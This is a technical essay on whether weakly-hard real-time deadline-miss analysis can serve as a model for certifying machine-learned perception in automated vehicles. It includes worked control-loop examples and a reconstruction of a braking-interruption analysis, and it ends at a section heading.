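# Certifying learned perception with intermittent errors in automated vehicles

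## Missed deadlines and perception errors: the background

An automated vehicle detects other road users with machine-learned software, which is sometimes wrong for a few frames at a time. (A frame is one sensor snapshot and the output the vehicle computes from it.) Certifying the software requires showing that the vehicle stays safe despite these errors. In real-time engineering, the field that deals with computations that have to finish on time, engineers can already prove that a control loop is safe even though some of its computations finish late. It is an open question whether this kind of argument extends to learned perception.

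A car is approaching a stopped car at 20 metres per second, and its braking controller computes a new command 20 times a second. If too many other programs share the processor and the controller fails to produce a command for three cycles in a row, the brakes hold their previous setting for 150 milliseconds, and the car travels three metres. With a faster or less busy processor, every computation finishes on time, but the detector, the program that picks out objects in the camera image, may still miss the stopped car in three consecutive frames. That error also lasts 150 milliseconds, and the car travels the same three metres.

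For an overloaded processor, an engineer can often show that three late results in a row are harmless and that a fourth will not follow. To do the same for a learned detector, the engineer would need a limit such as "at most three wrong frames in a row", a proof that the car still brakes in time under that limit, and evidence that the detector stays within it.

Certification means that an authority, or in some countries the manufacturer, declares based on documented evidence that a component meets its safety requirements in its intended use. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) recommend an assurance case for this purpose, a structured argument that ties statistical evidence and design records to safety goals. According to *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), accuracy on a test set is not enough where requirements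 are strictest, and the system also needs mechanisms that detect and control unsafe behaviour during operation.

### Periodic tasks and their deadlines

Control software runs largely as periodic tasks, programs that a clock starts again and again. Three numbers describe such a task in *Weakly Hard Schedulability Analysis for Fixed Priority Scheduling of Periodic Real-Time Tasks*:

- the worst-case execution time C, the longest that one run can take
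- the relative deadline D, the time allowed between the start signal and the end of the run
- the period T, the time between start signals.

Engineers call a single run a job. Often a job's deadline is the next start signal, which comes a time T after the previous one. In that case, a job that starts at time a hits its deadline if it finishes no later than a + T, and misses it otherwise (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021, *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*). For a controller that runs 20 times a second, T is 50 milliseconds.

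A job can be late even when its execution time is far shorter than its period, because tasks with higher priority take the processor first. In an example from the schedulability paper, a low-priority task that needs 2 time units in every 6 shares a processor with a task that needs 1 unit in every 3 and another that needs 3 units in every 15. The processor is busy only about 87 percent of the time, but if all three tasks start together, one of the first three low-priority jobs is late. With slightly different start times, two of the three are late. The outcome is sensitive to such changes, but an analyst can calculate it from the execution times, periods and priorities before the vehicle drives.

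In a hard real-time system, no job may miss its deadline, while in a soft one jobs may miss deadlines, usually in no predictable pattern. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosi, 2001) defined a class between the two, for systems that tolerate "a clearly specified degree of missed deadlines". The practical case for this class, made in *Know the Unknowns* (Zhu, Li and colleagues), is that purely hard deadlines push designers towards pessimistic designs and oversized hardware, while soft deadlines allow probabilistic guarantees at best. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for formal analysis of weakly-hard constraints, points out that such analysis can still give a deterministic guarantee.

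*Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) describes an automotive task that sends throttle commands 20 times a second and can accept at most three missed deadlines in 20 activations, or one second. With a fourth miss, the vehicle may arrive late or even collide with something. According to *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024), the state-estimation and control software of CALLISTO, a reusable rocket that the French, German and Japanese space agencies are developing, also tolerates an occasional miss with negligible loss of performance.

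### Where weakly-hard constraints come from

In 1995 Moncef Hamdaoui and Parameswaran Ramanathan introduced the (m,k)-firm deadline for streams of jobs such as network messages. It requires at least m of any k consecutive jobs to meet their deadlines. Their scheduler gave a higher priority to a stream that was close to violating this requirement, which made violations less likely but did not rule them out.

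Bernat and colleagues made it possible for a designer to establish the limit in advance. They defined four constraints on the misses within a window of jobs, worked out exactly when one constraint is harder to satisfy than another, and gave tests for common scheduling methods. In the same year, Bernat and Cayssials (2001), in *Guaranteed on-line weakly-hard real-time systems*, required the number of misses to be "bounded and guaranteed off-line". During operation, their scheduler switches from normal mode to panic mode whenever a task would otherwise break its constraint. De Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026), in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*, call the weakly-hard model the state of the art for industrial control systems that must tolerate deterministic failures.

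### Window bounds and consecutive bounds

Write 1 for a job that meets its deadline and 0 for one that misses it. Ten jobs might then look like this:

1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1

A window bound has the form "at most e misses in any k consecutive jobs". The bound applies to overlapping windows, so checking separate blocks of k jobs is not enough. For example, suppose jobs 1 to 5 contain one miss and jobs 6 to 10 contain two, but jobs 3 to 7 contain three. Both blocks satisfy "at most 2 misses in any 5", but the full sequence violates it.

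A consecutive bound limits only how many misses may occur in a row. The longest run of misses in the string is two (jobs 6 and 7), so the string satisfies "at most 2 misses in a row". On its own, a consecutive bound is rather loose. For example, "at most 3 misses in a row" allows the pattern 0 0 0 1 to repeat forever, with three quarters of all jobs late. This bound is equivalent to the window bound "at most 3 misses in any 4 consecutive jobs", whereas "at most 3 misses in any 20 consecutive jobs" is far stricter.

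Vreman and colleagues present both limits alongside their counterparts for hits, which require at least h hits in any window, or at least h hits in a row within it. A finite-state machine can check each of these constraints, so they can be used in the safety proofs of the next section, but the size of the machine varies greatly. For "at most 3 misses in a row", it only has to store the number of misses since the last hit, and Xu, Ganguli and colleagues draw it with four states in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. For "at most 2 misses in any 300", it also has to store where in the window the misses lie, and de Maeyer and colleagues report that the smallest such machine has about 45,000 states.

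The meaning of the first number in a pair such as (m,k) varies between papers. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan used it for the number of met deadlines, but many later papers use it for missed ones, including *REPOSE* (2026), a study of the overhead of security measures in weakly-hard systems.

| Source | First number counts | "At most 2 misses in any 20" | Hard deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdaoui and Ramanathan | hits | (18, 20) | (1, 1) |
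| Xu and colleagues | hits | (18, 20) | (1, 1) |
| Zhu and colleagues | misses | (2, 20) | (0, 1) |
| *REPOSE* | misses | (2, 20) | (0, 1) |

A mix-up can remove the constraint entirely. The pair (1, 1) forbids every miss if read as a count of hits, but permits a miss in every job if read as a count of misses. The wording "at most e errors (or misses) in any k consecutive frames" avoids the problem.

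### The perception chain

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, divide a driving system into perception, planning and control, and treat perception as a form of measurement, with an uncertainty like any other. In more detail, the chain usually runs as follows:

1. A sensor, such as a camera or a LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), delivers a snapshot.
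2. A learned detector, usually a deep neural network, turns the snapshot into a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a size and a confidence score.
3. A tracker links the detections across frames, keeps an object alive through short gaps and estimates its motion.
4. A planner chooses a path and a speed.
5. A controller computes steering, throttle and brake commands.

Some designs have few stages between perception and control. In the cruise-control example of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), one network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, another finds the lane, and the controller acts on both estimates. In one of the simulated bad-weather scenes, the detector reports no vehicle. The paper also notes that these networks have no error specification. For a periodic task, by contrast, an analyst can compute a pattern of deadline misses from the task's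 worst-case execution time (C), deadline (D) and period (T).

The chain can go wrong in several ways:

- False negative: the detector fails to report an object that is there.
- False positive: the detector reports an object that is not there, and the car may brake for nothing.
- Wrong class: the detector reports, say, a pedestrian as a vehicle. Planners often predict an object's path from its class, so the prediction goes wrong too. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a fatal crash in which the software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle.
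- Wrong position or size: the object is there, but not where the detector places it. Repeated errors of this kind can also give a wrong speed. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), the car misjudges the speed of an oncoming vehicle and makes a hazardous left turn.
- Unstable identity: the tracker treats one pedestrian as a new object from one frame to the next and discards the motion history.

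Sämann and colleagues add unreliable confidence scores and excessive computation time to the list. Computation time matters because perception software has deadlines like any other task. Buttazzo (2024) observes in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* that a correct prediction can make the system fail if it comes too late.

Sämann and colleagues also distinguish an error, a measurable malfunction of the network, from a failure, a malfunction of the whole driving system. Not every error leads to a failure, and a weakly-hard argument has to show that the errors it permits do not lead to one.

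### Intermittent and permanent errors

An intermittent error comes and goes while the same object is in view, whereas a permanent error lasts the whole time. A detector makes a permanent error if, for example, it never reports an overturned lorry because its training data contained none. No useful limit on wrong frames per window can cover such an error, because every window fills with wrong frames. The timing argument can therefore be a model only for intermittent errors.

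*When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025), which tests a system for spotting dangerous traffic situations, reports a failure case in which an intermittent detection error affected the system's later output. The images were blurry and the object was small, and the detector missed it in frames 25 and 30. The detector found the object in frame 35, when it was already very close, but the system gave it an attention score of only 0.56 because the component that accumulates evidence over time had no earlier detections to use.

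Sämann and colleagues trace network errors to "systematic and latent weaknesses" triggered by particular inputs, so intermittent errors are not necessarily random. The weakness is always present, but the error lasts only as long as the triggering input. An error caused by a reflection may last a frame or two, while one caused by fog can last the whole drive. According to *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring LiDAR detectors, failures often build up gradually as occlusion increases or a sensor degrades. Neighbouring digits in a string of perception results are therefore likely to be related.

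### From "deadline met" to "frame correct"

The proposed translation replaces jobs with frames, with 1 for a correct frame and 0 for a wrong one. The definitions above then apply unchanged. A detector satisfies a window bound if it is wrong in at most e of any k consecutive frames.

Earlier work has partly extended the idea of a missed deadline to wrong results. In the framework of Zhu and colleagues, a "miss" can also be a job that the system skips on purpose or one spoiled by a soft error (a wrong result from a passing hardware fault). Liang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance*, use the deadlines that a control task may miss to make room for fault-tolerance techniques, such as running a task again to expose a soft error. Running a learned detector again does not correct a false negative, because the same network will normally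 produce the same output on the same frame. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues use other tools, such as limits on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

Missed deadlines are also easier to detect than perception errors. A clock shows that a result is late, and the designer can decide beforehand how the vehicle should respond. A false negative arrives on time and looks like a clear road. *TRIM* calls such errors silent because the planner gets no sign that an object is missing. The network's own scores don't reliably reveal these errors, since a network can be wrong with high confidence, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns.

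Translating missed deadlines into perception errors requires a choice, even with perfect hindsight. A fixed deadline determines which outputs are late, but someone has to define which outputs are correct, and different definitions produce different strings of correct and incorrect outputs from the same drive.

Which missed objects count as errors depends on the application. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* treats a pedestrian detection system as wrong when it misses a person, and gives less weight to small birds or distant vehicles. That is sensible for pedestrian detection, but distant vehicles matter a good deal for a car on a motorway.

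The pattern of errors also depends on whether they are counted per frame or per object. Suppose two pedestrians are in view and the detector misses them alternately over four frames. If one missed pedestrian makes the whole frame wrong, the string is 0 0 0 0, with 0 marking an error, so there are four errors in a row. Counting each pedestrian separately gives 0 1 0 1 and 1 0 1 0. The detector never misses the same pedestrian in two consecutive frames, so a tracker might bridge all of these gaps. Counting per object, however, requires matching each pedestrian to the right detection in every frame, which is hard in a crowd.

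The definition of a correct frame has to tolerate some position error, and a tolerance that looks strict can still allow a dangerous error in speed. Suppose a system produces ten frames a second, and a frame is correct if the reported position of an oncoming car is within half a metre of the truth. In three consecutive frames the errors are half a metre too near, zero, and half a metre too far. All three frames are correct, so the string is 1 1 1. But the error has shifted by one metre in 0.2 seconds, so a speed computed from these positions alone is off by 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour. To exclude this case, the definition would also have to limit how much the error may change from one frame to the next.

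## A control loop that stays safe when deadlines are missed

The timing proof that serves as the model for perception has two parts. Scheduling analysis uses the execution times, periods and priorities of all tasks on a processor to derive a bound on deadline misses, such as "at most 2 misses in any 5 consecutive jobs". Control analysis then uses a model of the vehicle's motion to show that the vehicle stays safe under every sequence of hits and misses within that bound. Software engineers can do the first part and control engineers the second, and they only have to agree on the bound and on what the system does after a miss.

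### From execution times to a bound

With hard deadlines, an analyst only has to check the critical instant, when all tasks start at the same moment. A task that meets its deadline in this case will always meet it. This shortcut fails once jobs may run late, because a late job can also delay the next one. In the three-task example from the previous section, a simultaneous start did not cause the most misses. Bernat and colleagues assumed that the designer knows the initial start time of every task, but *Weakly Hard Schedulability Analysis for Fixed Priority Scheduling of Periodic Real-Time Tasks* points out that a small change in one of these times can invalidate the result.

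That paper's own method covers all start times at once. It uses a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns have to be whole numbers (here 0 or 1). The method works as follows:

1. The analyst picks a task and a window of k consecutive jobs.
2. The start times of the higher-priority tasks and the finish times of the k jobs become unknowns. Inequalities connect them. For example, a job cannot finish until the processor has completed both the job itself and all higher-priority work that arrived in the meantime.
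3. Each job gets an unknown that is 1 if the job misses its deadline and 0 if it meets it. The sum of these unknowns is the number of misses in the window.
4. To test the bound "at most e misses in any k", the analyst adds the requirement that the sum is at least e + 1, and runs a solver.

If the solver shows that there is no solution, no choice of start times leads to more than e misses, so the bound holds. If it finds a solution, the bound may still hold, because the method saves computing time by letting the number of interfering jobs take fractional values, which admits some schedules that no processor could produce. The solver only has to consider windows that begin with a miss right after a hit, because one of these always contains the largest number of misses.

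The paper applies the method to fuel-injection software with about 1,000 functions, grouped into 15 tasks. One task needs up to 0.8 seconds of processor time every 2 seconds, and sometimes finishes late because a lower-priority task is using a resource it needs. The analysis proved that this task misses at most 2 deadlines in any 5 jobs, 3 in any 10 and 4 in any 15. It could not confirm any of these bounds with one fewer miss. Most tests took less than two minutes, but the solver needed almost half an hour to decide whether the task misses at most 3 deadlines in any 15 jobs.

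The paper also tests the analysis on 6,253 randomly generated task sets, in each of which the lowest-priority task could miss its deadline. At 95 percent processor load, the analysis ruled out two misses in a row for 80 to 85 percent of the sets, and three in a row for more than 98 percent. Limits on the total number of misses within a window were harder to prove. For sets of ten tasks at the same load, the analysis confirmed "at most 3 misses in any 10" for only 17.6 percent, compared with 99.1 percent at 80 percent load.

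All these windows contain at most 20 jobs. A bound for a short window also gives a bound for a longer one. If a task misses at most e deadlines in any 20 jobs, it misses at most 50e in any 1,000. This bound is rather pessimistic, because it assumes that the worst window occurs 50 times in a row.

Other methods can also obtain a bound. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* extends an older technique, response-time analysis, to tasks that share several processor cores, and doesn't need integer programming. In 2014, Dhruva, Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that gives a more detailed result than a pair of numbers. The engineer models the system's timing with state machines that contain clocks, and the method constructs a simpler state machine that describes the miss patterns of one task. The control half of the proof also uses this kind of machine.

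### What the system does after a miss

In a common design called logical execution time, a new command always takes effect at the start of the next period, even if the job finishes early. Xu and colleagues explain that this makes the vehicle's motion independent of the software's exact timing, provided that the job finishes within its period. The control analysis then needs only a record of whether each job met its deadline, which can be written as a string of ones and zeros.

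After a miss there is no new command, so the designer has to decide in advance what the steering, throttle or brakes receive instead. Xu and colleagues describe two policies:

- Hold: the last successfully computed command stays in force.
- Zero: the system sets the command to zero.

The designer also has to decide what happens to the late job, and again there are two policies:

- Kill: the scheduler aborts the late job and starts the next one on time.
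- Skip-next: the late job runs to its end, and the scheduler skips the next one.

The choice can change how many misses are safe. Suppose x is a deviation that the controller should keep near zero, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step, the new deviation is

x' = 1.1x + u,

where u is the controller's command. Without any command, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step. On a hit, the controller sets u = −0.6x, which gives x' = 0.5x, so the deviation halves. (For simplicity, the command takes effect immediately here.) The deviation starts between −1 and 1, and the system is safe as long as it stays between −1.5 and 1.5.

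Under the zero policy, a missed deadline sets u = 0, so x' = 1.1x. Starting from x = 1, five consecutive misses take x to 1.10, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 and 1.61. Four misses in a row are safe, and the fifth takes the car over the limit.

Under the hold policy, this loop can tolerate only two misses in a row, half as many as under the zero policy. Suppose x = 1 at a hit. The controller sets u = −0.6, and the deviation falls to 0.5. If misses follow, u stays at −0.6, and the next values of x are −0.05, −0.66, −1.32 and −2.05. The command was right for x = 1, but it remains in force after the car has crossed the centre of the lane. Three misses in a row are too many because the deviation grows each time the pattern repeats. The first three misses bring its size to 1.32, and if the next hit comes at that point, another three take it to 1.74.

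In most of the tests by Xu and colleagues, hold did better than zero. They compared the four combinations of policies on models of an electrical circuit, an electric steering system, an aircraft's pitch control and an F1Tenth car (a small autonomous racing car). For the aircraft and the racing car, hold with kill gave the smallest deviation at all 100 points counted, and zero with kill at none. For the steering system, zero with kill gave the smallest deviation at 100 points and hold with kill at 95. Skip-next never gave the smallest deviation on any of the four models. No policy is best for every vehicle, so a proof for one policy does not apply to another.

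### An automaton for the allowed sequences

There are 2^100 possible strings of hits and misses for 100 jobs, and even a strict bound usually leaves too many to check one at a time. Xu and colleagues therefore represent the bound as a finite-state machine, or finite automaton, with labelled arrows between its states.

For "at most 4 misses in a row", the automaton has five states, numbered 0 to 4, which record the number of misses since the last hit. It starts in state 0. A hit leads from any state back to state 0, and a miss leads to the next higher state, except in state 4, which has no arrow for a miss. The automaton accepts a string if there is an arrow for every digit, so it accepts exactly the strings that satisfy the bound. For example, it accepts 0 0 0 0 1 0 but rejects 0 0 0 0 0, because it is in state 4 when it reaches the fifth miss.

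Each arrow also stands for a change in the vehicle's state. In the example with the zero policy, a hit multiplies x by 0.5 and a miss multiplies it by 1.1. In a realistic model, x is a list of quantities such as position and heading, and each arrow has a matrix instead of a number. Under the hold policy, the list must also include the last command, because the next position depends on it.

The next step is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state that the vehicle could be in at a given time. Xu and colleagues keep a separate set for each state of the automaton. Let Rₚ(t) be the set of vehicle states that are possible at step t when exactly p misses have occurred since the last hit, and let n be the largest permitted number of misses in a row. With H as the matrix for a hit and M as the matrix for a miss, the recurrence is:

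- R₀(t) = the convex hull of H·R₀(t−1), H·R₁(t−1), …, H·Rₙ(t−1)
- Rₚ(t) = M·Rₚ₋₁(t−1), for p = 1, …, n

At t = 0, R₀ contains the possible starting states and all other sets are empty. The first line covers a hit, which can follow any permitted number of misses. Its convex hull, the smallest set that contains all the listed sets and has no gaps or dents, replaces a growing collection of sets with a single one. In the second line, the loop can have p misses since the last hit only if it had p − 1 one step earlier and then missed again.

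In the example, every set is an interval that extends equally far on both sides of zero, so one number describes it. With at most four misses in a row under the zero policy, the recurrence gives the following largest values of |x|:

| Step | No miss since last hit | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses | 4 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.21 | – | – |
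| 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.33 | – |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest value is 1.46, at step 4. Any five consecutive steps include at least one hit, so over five steps the deviation shrinks to at most 0.73 times its earlier value. Later peaks are therefore lower, and the next is 1.07, at step 9. These six rows cover every permitted sequence of any length.

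The calculation is less exact in several dimensions, because the convex hull usually contains states that no permitted sequence can reach. This excess can grow with every step. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it may be too high to be useful, or even grow without limit for a loop that is safe.

Xu and colleagues compare the recurrence with two alternatives. The simplest method ignores the automaton and allows any arrow at any step. The most precise, called bounded runs, follows every permitted sequence exactly for a limited number of steps, then takes one convex hull for each state of the automaton and starts again. They tested all three with up to three misses in a row over 150 steps. The simplest method gave a finite bound only for the electrical circuit, and only under the zero and kill policy. The recurrence gave one for the circuit under every policy, but for no other system.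 Bounded runs gave a finite bound in every case it completed within an hour.

Bounded runs are precise, but their computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps between hulls. A short interval was enough for the electrical circuit, so the method covered 1,000 steps in about a second under hold and kill.

### Case study: the racing car

Xu and colleagues define safety by how far the vehicle strays from its nominal trajectory, the path it would follow if every job met its deadline. The deviation is the largest distance between the actual and nominal trajectories at any step within a fixed time horizon. The loop is safe if an upper bound on the deviation lies within a safety margin that the designer chooses.

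In the case study, the racing car's controller runs every 20 milliseconds with the zero and kill policies, and the safety margin is 0.01. With at most one miss in a row, the deviation is at most 0.0070, so the car is safe. With at most two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169, which exceeds the margin. The bound may be higher than any deviation the car would actually reach, but the designer has no proof of safety for two misses in a row, and has to change the controller or the schedule, or calculate a tighter bound.

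The method requires a linear model, but a car's steering is not linear, so Xu and colleagues use a linear approximation for driving nearly straight ahead. The bound of 0.0070 is proven for this model, but someone would still have to show that the model is close enough to the real car, especially in sharp bends.

Another of their examples shows why the proof has to cover every permitted sequence. The loop needs at least one hit in any three consecutive jobs, and the time horizon is only five steps. Two randomly chosen sequences produced deviations of at most 0.0482. Further sampling found the true maximum, 0.3157, which is more than six times as large. Xu and colleagues use random sampling to find promising schedules quickly, but they check the final schedule with the deterministic method.

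### Why stability does not imply safety

Much of the research on missed deadlines concerns stability, which roughly means that a disturbance dies out over time. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) shows how to prove stability for a controller that was not designed to handle missed deadlines. The proof uses the joint spectral radius, which is the highest long-run growth factor per step that any permitted sequence of met and missed deadlines can produce. If it is below 1, disturbances die out under every permitted sequence. The paper applies the method to a synthetic example and an industrial case. Vreman and colleagues extended stability analysis to more general miss patterns and to different policies for handling a miss.

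For the lane example with the zero policy, an analyst can check stability by hand. A run of n misses followed by one hit multiplies the deviation by 0.5 × 1.1ⁿ. If this factor is below 1, the deviation shrinks from one run to the next.

| Misses in a row | Peak of the first run, from x = 1 | Factor per run and hit | Stable? | Safe (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | yes | yes |
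| 5 | 1.61 | 0.81 | yes | no |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.97 | yes | no |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.07 | no | no |

The loop is stable with up to seven misses in a row but safe only with up to four. With five, six or seven, the deviation decays in the long run, but the car leaves its safe range during the first run of misses. Similarly, the racing car's joint spectral radius is at most 0.944 for one miss in a row and 0.959 for two, so its loop is stable in both cases, but the proof of safety succeeds only for one.

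In 2021, Vreman, Cervin and Maggio also argued that stability cannot be the only criterion. They examined bursts of missed deadlines and how well a system performs while it returns to normal operation. They used a Furuta pendulum as their test system, which stands upside down on a rotating arm and falls if the controller stops correcting it.

### Missing deadlines on purpose

A designer who knows how many missed deadlines are safe can also plan which ones to miss. For each controller, Xu and colleagues search for the smallest number of deadlines it must meet per window to keep the deviation within its margin. They then combine the automata of all controllers and look for a schedule that satisfies every bound. Such a schedule can exist even if meeting every deadline would take more processor time than is available.

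They tried this with five controllers, including those for a car's suspension and cruise control. With 15-millisecond time slots, only one controller could run per slot, and no safe schedule existed. With 28-millisecond slots, there was a safe schedule that required no changes to the controllers. A schedule with 40-millisecond slots was possible only after they recalculated how strongly the controllers react.

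*REPOSE* uses the permitted deadline misses for computer security. When a task behaves as if it were under attack, the scheduler can clear its memory or restart it, even if the task then misses its deadline. The scheduler first checks that the miss would not violate the task's bound. If attacks are so frequent that another miss would violate it, the scheduler raises an alarm instead. The paper reports an overhead of 0.06 percent at 80 percent processor load, compared with 29 percent under hard deadlines.

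These designs are possible because the scheduler decides which job runs and can ensure that a job meets its deadline when the bound allows no more misses. The vehicle's software can run a learned detector on time, but it cannot ensure a correct result on the next frame when the last three were wrong.

### The five assumptions of the proof

The argument from execution times to a safe vehicle depends on five assumptions:

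1. The system notices a miss. The hold and zero policies only work if the software knows that the new command has not arrived. For a late job, a clock is enough. Other faults are harder to notice, and *REPOSE* simply assumes that its attack detector works correctly and leaves the detector's design to other research.

2. The effect of a miss on the control input is known. The automaton needs a definite number or matrix for each miss. In the lane example, this number is 1.1 because the designer has decided that the command will be zero. If a miss could produce any command at all, the reachable set would have to include the result of every possible command, and would soon extend beyond the safe range.

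3. The bound follows from a model of what causes the misses. The analyst derives it from execution times, periods and priorities, and does not infer it from the number of misses in a test drive. The result is only as good as these inputs. Xu and colleagues point out that caches and other features of modern processors make execution times highly variable, so the true worst case is hard to determine. If a job can take longer than the analyst assumed, the proven bound may be wrong. The timing proof is therefore not free of empirical assumptions either, but it reduces them to a few quantities that engineers can examine separately.

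4. The cause of the misses does not depend on the driving situation. Software may take longer in heavy traffic than on an empty road, but a correct worst-case execution time covers both, so the same bound applies everywhere. This matters because a miss during an emergency manoeuvre can do far more harm than one during steady driving. The control analysis allows for the worst timing by checking all permitted sequences, including those in which the misses come at the most dangerous moment. It cannot allow for a situation that causes more misses than the bound permits.

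5. One hit restores correct information. In the automaton for a consecutive bound, a single hit leads back to state 0, no matter how many misses came before. This is justified if the controller calculates its command from a fresh and correct measurement. *REPOSE* makes a similar assumption explicit: its tasks keep no memory of earlier states and recalculate everything from the current input. Software that does rely on memory, such as a tracker that needs several detections to estimate an object's speed, may need more than one good input to recover. In the lane example, if the first hit after a gap had no effect, a run of four misses would act like a run of five, and the deviation would reach 1.61.

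## How many missed detections a braking car can tolerate

A control job that misses its deadline leaves the brakes with an old command or none. If a detector misses a stopped car, the planner still computes a new command on time, but it plans for an empty road and may make the car speed up. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) calculates how many such misses a braking car can tolerate. In its main example, the car stops safely as long as the detector misses the stopped car in fewer than 19 of 150 frames, no matter which ones.

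STEAM is an error model, and MoSAFE is an analysis method that uses it. Both extend ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers systems that can be dangerous even though nothing in them is broken, for example because a detector's range is too short. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, but it gives them no way to describe errors that develop over time, such as a series of false negatives.

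STEAM adds the term "hazardous error sequence" for a particular series of errors that leads to dangerous behaviour, and "hazardous error pattern" for a class of such sequences, for example "19 or more false negatives within 150 frames".

STEAM also separates the conditions that affect only how often a detector misses an object from those that affect only how many misses are safe. The colour of a stopped car may affect how often a camera-based detector misses it, while road friction affects how many misses are safe. An engineer can therefore calculate the safe number of misses without knowing how the detector works, then test the detector against that number.

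### The braking scenario

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), and another car is standing 117.5 metres ahead. The planner aims to stop 5 metres behind it. It continually calculates the constant braking rate that would achieve this:

a = v² / (2(d − 5)),

where v is the car's speed and d the distance to the stopped car. The car then behaves as follows:

- If a is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake yet. It holds its top speed of 15 metres per second, or accelerates at 1 m/s² until it reaches that speed.
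- If a is between 1 and 8 m/s², the car brakes at that rate.
- If a is above 8 m/s², or the stopped car is less than 5 metres away, the car brakes at 8 m/s², its maximum.

At the start, a is exactly 1 m/s². Without errors it stays constant, and the car stops after 15 seconds. With one frame every 0.1 seconds, the approach takes 150 frames.

If the tracker reports no object, the planner receives the maximum detection range as the distance. The calculated braking rate falls below 1 m/s², and the car accelerates. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call this an unintended braking interruption. When the tracker reports the stopped car again, the calculated braking rate is higher than before the interruption, because the approaching car is closer and moving faster than planned. The approaching car can make up for the interruption by braking harder, but only up to 8 m/s².

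Unlike the timing proof, this model doesn't assume that the system notices a missed detection. When a miss occurs, the planner carries on as if the road were clear. The model must still specify how a miss affects the car, which here gains at most 0.1 metres per second in each missed step.

### The shortest interruption that causes contact

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the shortest interruption that can lead to contact lasts 1.97 seconds. They mention a closed-form solution but do not give it, so the derivation below is a reconstruction from the scenario's numbers.

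Suppose the car has slowed down to a speed v when an interruption of t seconds begins.

1. The car has been braking at 1 m/s² and would need another v²/2 metres to stop. The stopped car is therefore v²/2 + 5 metres away.
2. During the interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s². It reaches a speed of v + t and travels vt + t²/2 metres.
3. It then brakes at 8 m/s² and needs (v + t)²/16 metres to stop.
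4. The two cars just touch if the distances from steps 2 and 3 add up to the distance from step 1:

vt + t²/2 + (v + t)²/16 = v²/2 + 5

Collecting the terms gives

(7/16)v² − (9/8)tv + 5 − (9/16)t² = 0.

For a given t, this is a quadratic equation in v. If it has no real solution, an interruption of that length is harmless at every speed. A real solution exists only if

(81/64)t² − (7/4)(5 − (9/16)t²) ≥ 0,

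which simplifies to t² ≥ 35/9. The smallest such t is about 1.97 seconds, which matches the published value. The corresponding speed is v = 9t/7, or about 2.5 metres per second.

The same equations show what an interruption of 1.97 seconds does at other points of the approach:

| Speed when the interruption begins (m/s) | Speed when it ends (m/s) | Distance left to the stopped car (m) | Braking afterwards (m/s²) | Final gap (m) |
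|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.0 | 87.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 33.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

An interruption in detection is most dangerous when the car has already slowed and is about 8 metres from the stopped car, because an earlier interruption leaves more room to brake and a later one begins at a lower speed. The emergency-braking monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) also failed at low speeds. In tests with a braking vehicle ahead, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts, but these were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which its measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact.

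An interruption of 1.97 seconds leads to contact at practically zero speed. Longer interruptions cause harder impacts, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide into four severity classes, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). They conservatively assume that the moving car's speed changes by the full impact speed, although the change is about half that if both cars have the same mass.

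An impact at more than about 5.2 metres per second takes the shortest interruption if the car hits the other one while still accelerating. In that case, the impact speed is v + t, and the car covers the whole distance v²/2 + 5 during the interruption. The reconstruction agrees with the published durations except for the last one:

| Impact speed (m/s) | Class boundary | Shortest interruption, published (s) | Shortest interruption, reconstructed (s) |
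|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first contact | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 5.3 | S0 to S1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 7.8 | S1 to S2 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 10.3 | S2 to S3 | 3.57 | 3.37 |

The last difference may come from a misprint or from a detail of the model that the paper does not explain. If 3.37 seconds is correct, the limit for avoiding the most severe crashes drops from 35 steps to 33, and the limit for avoiding any contact stays the same.

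### Why one long interruption is the worst case

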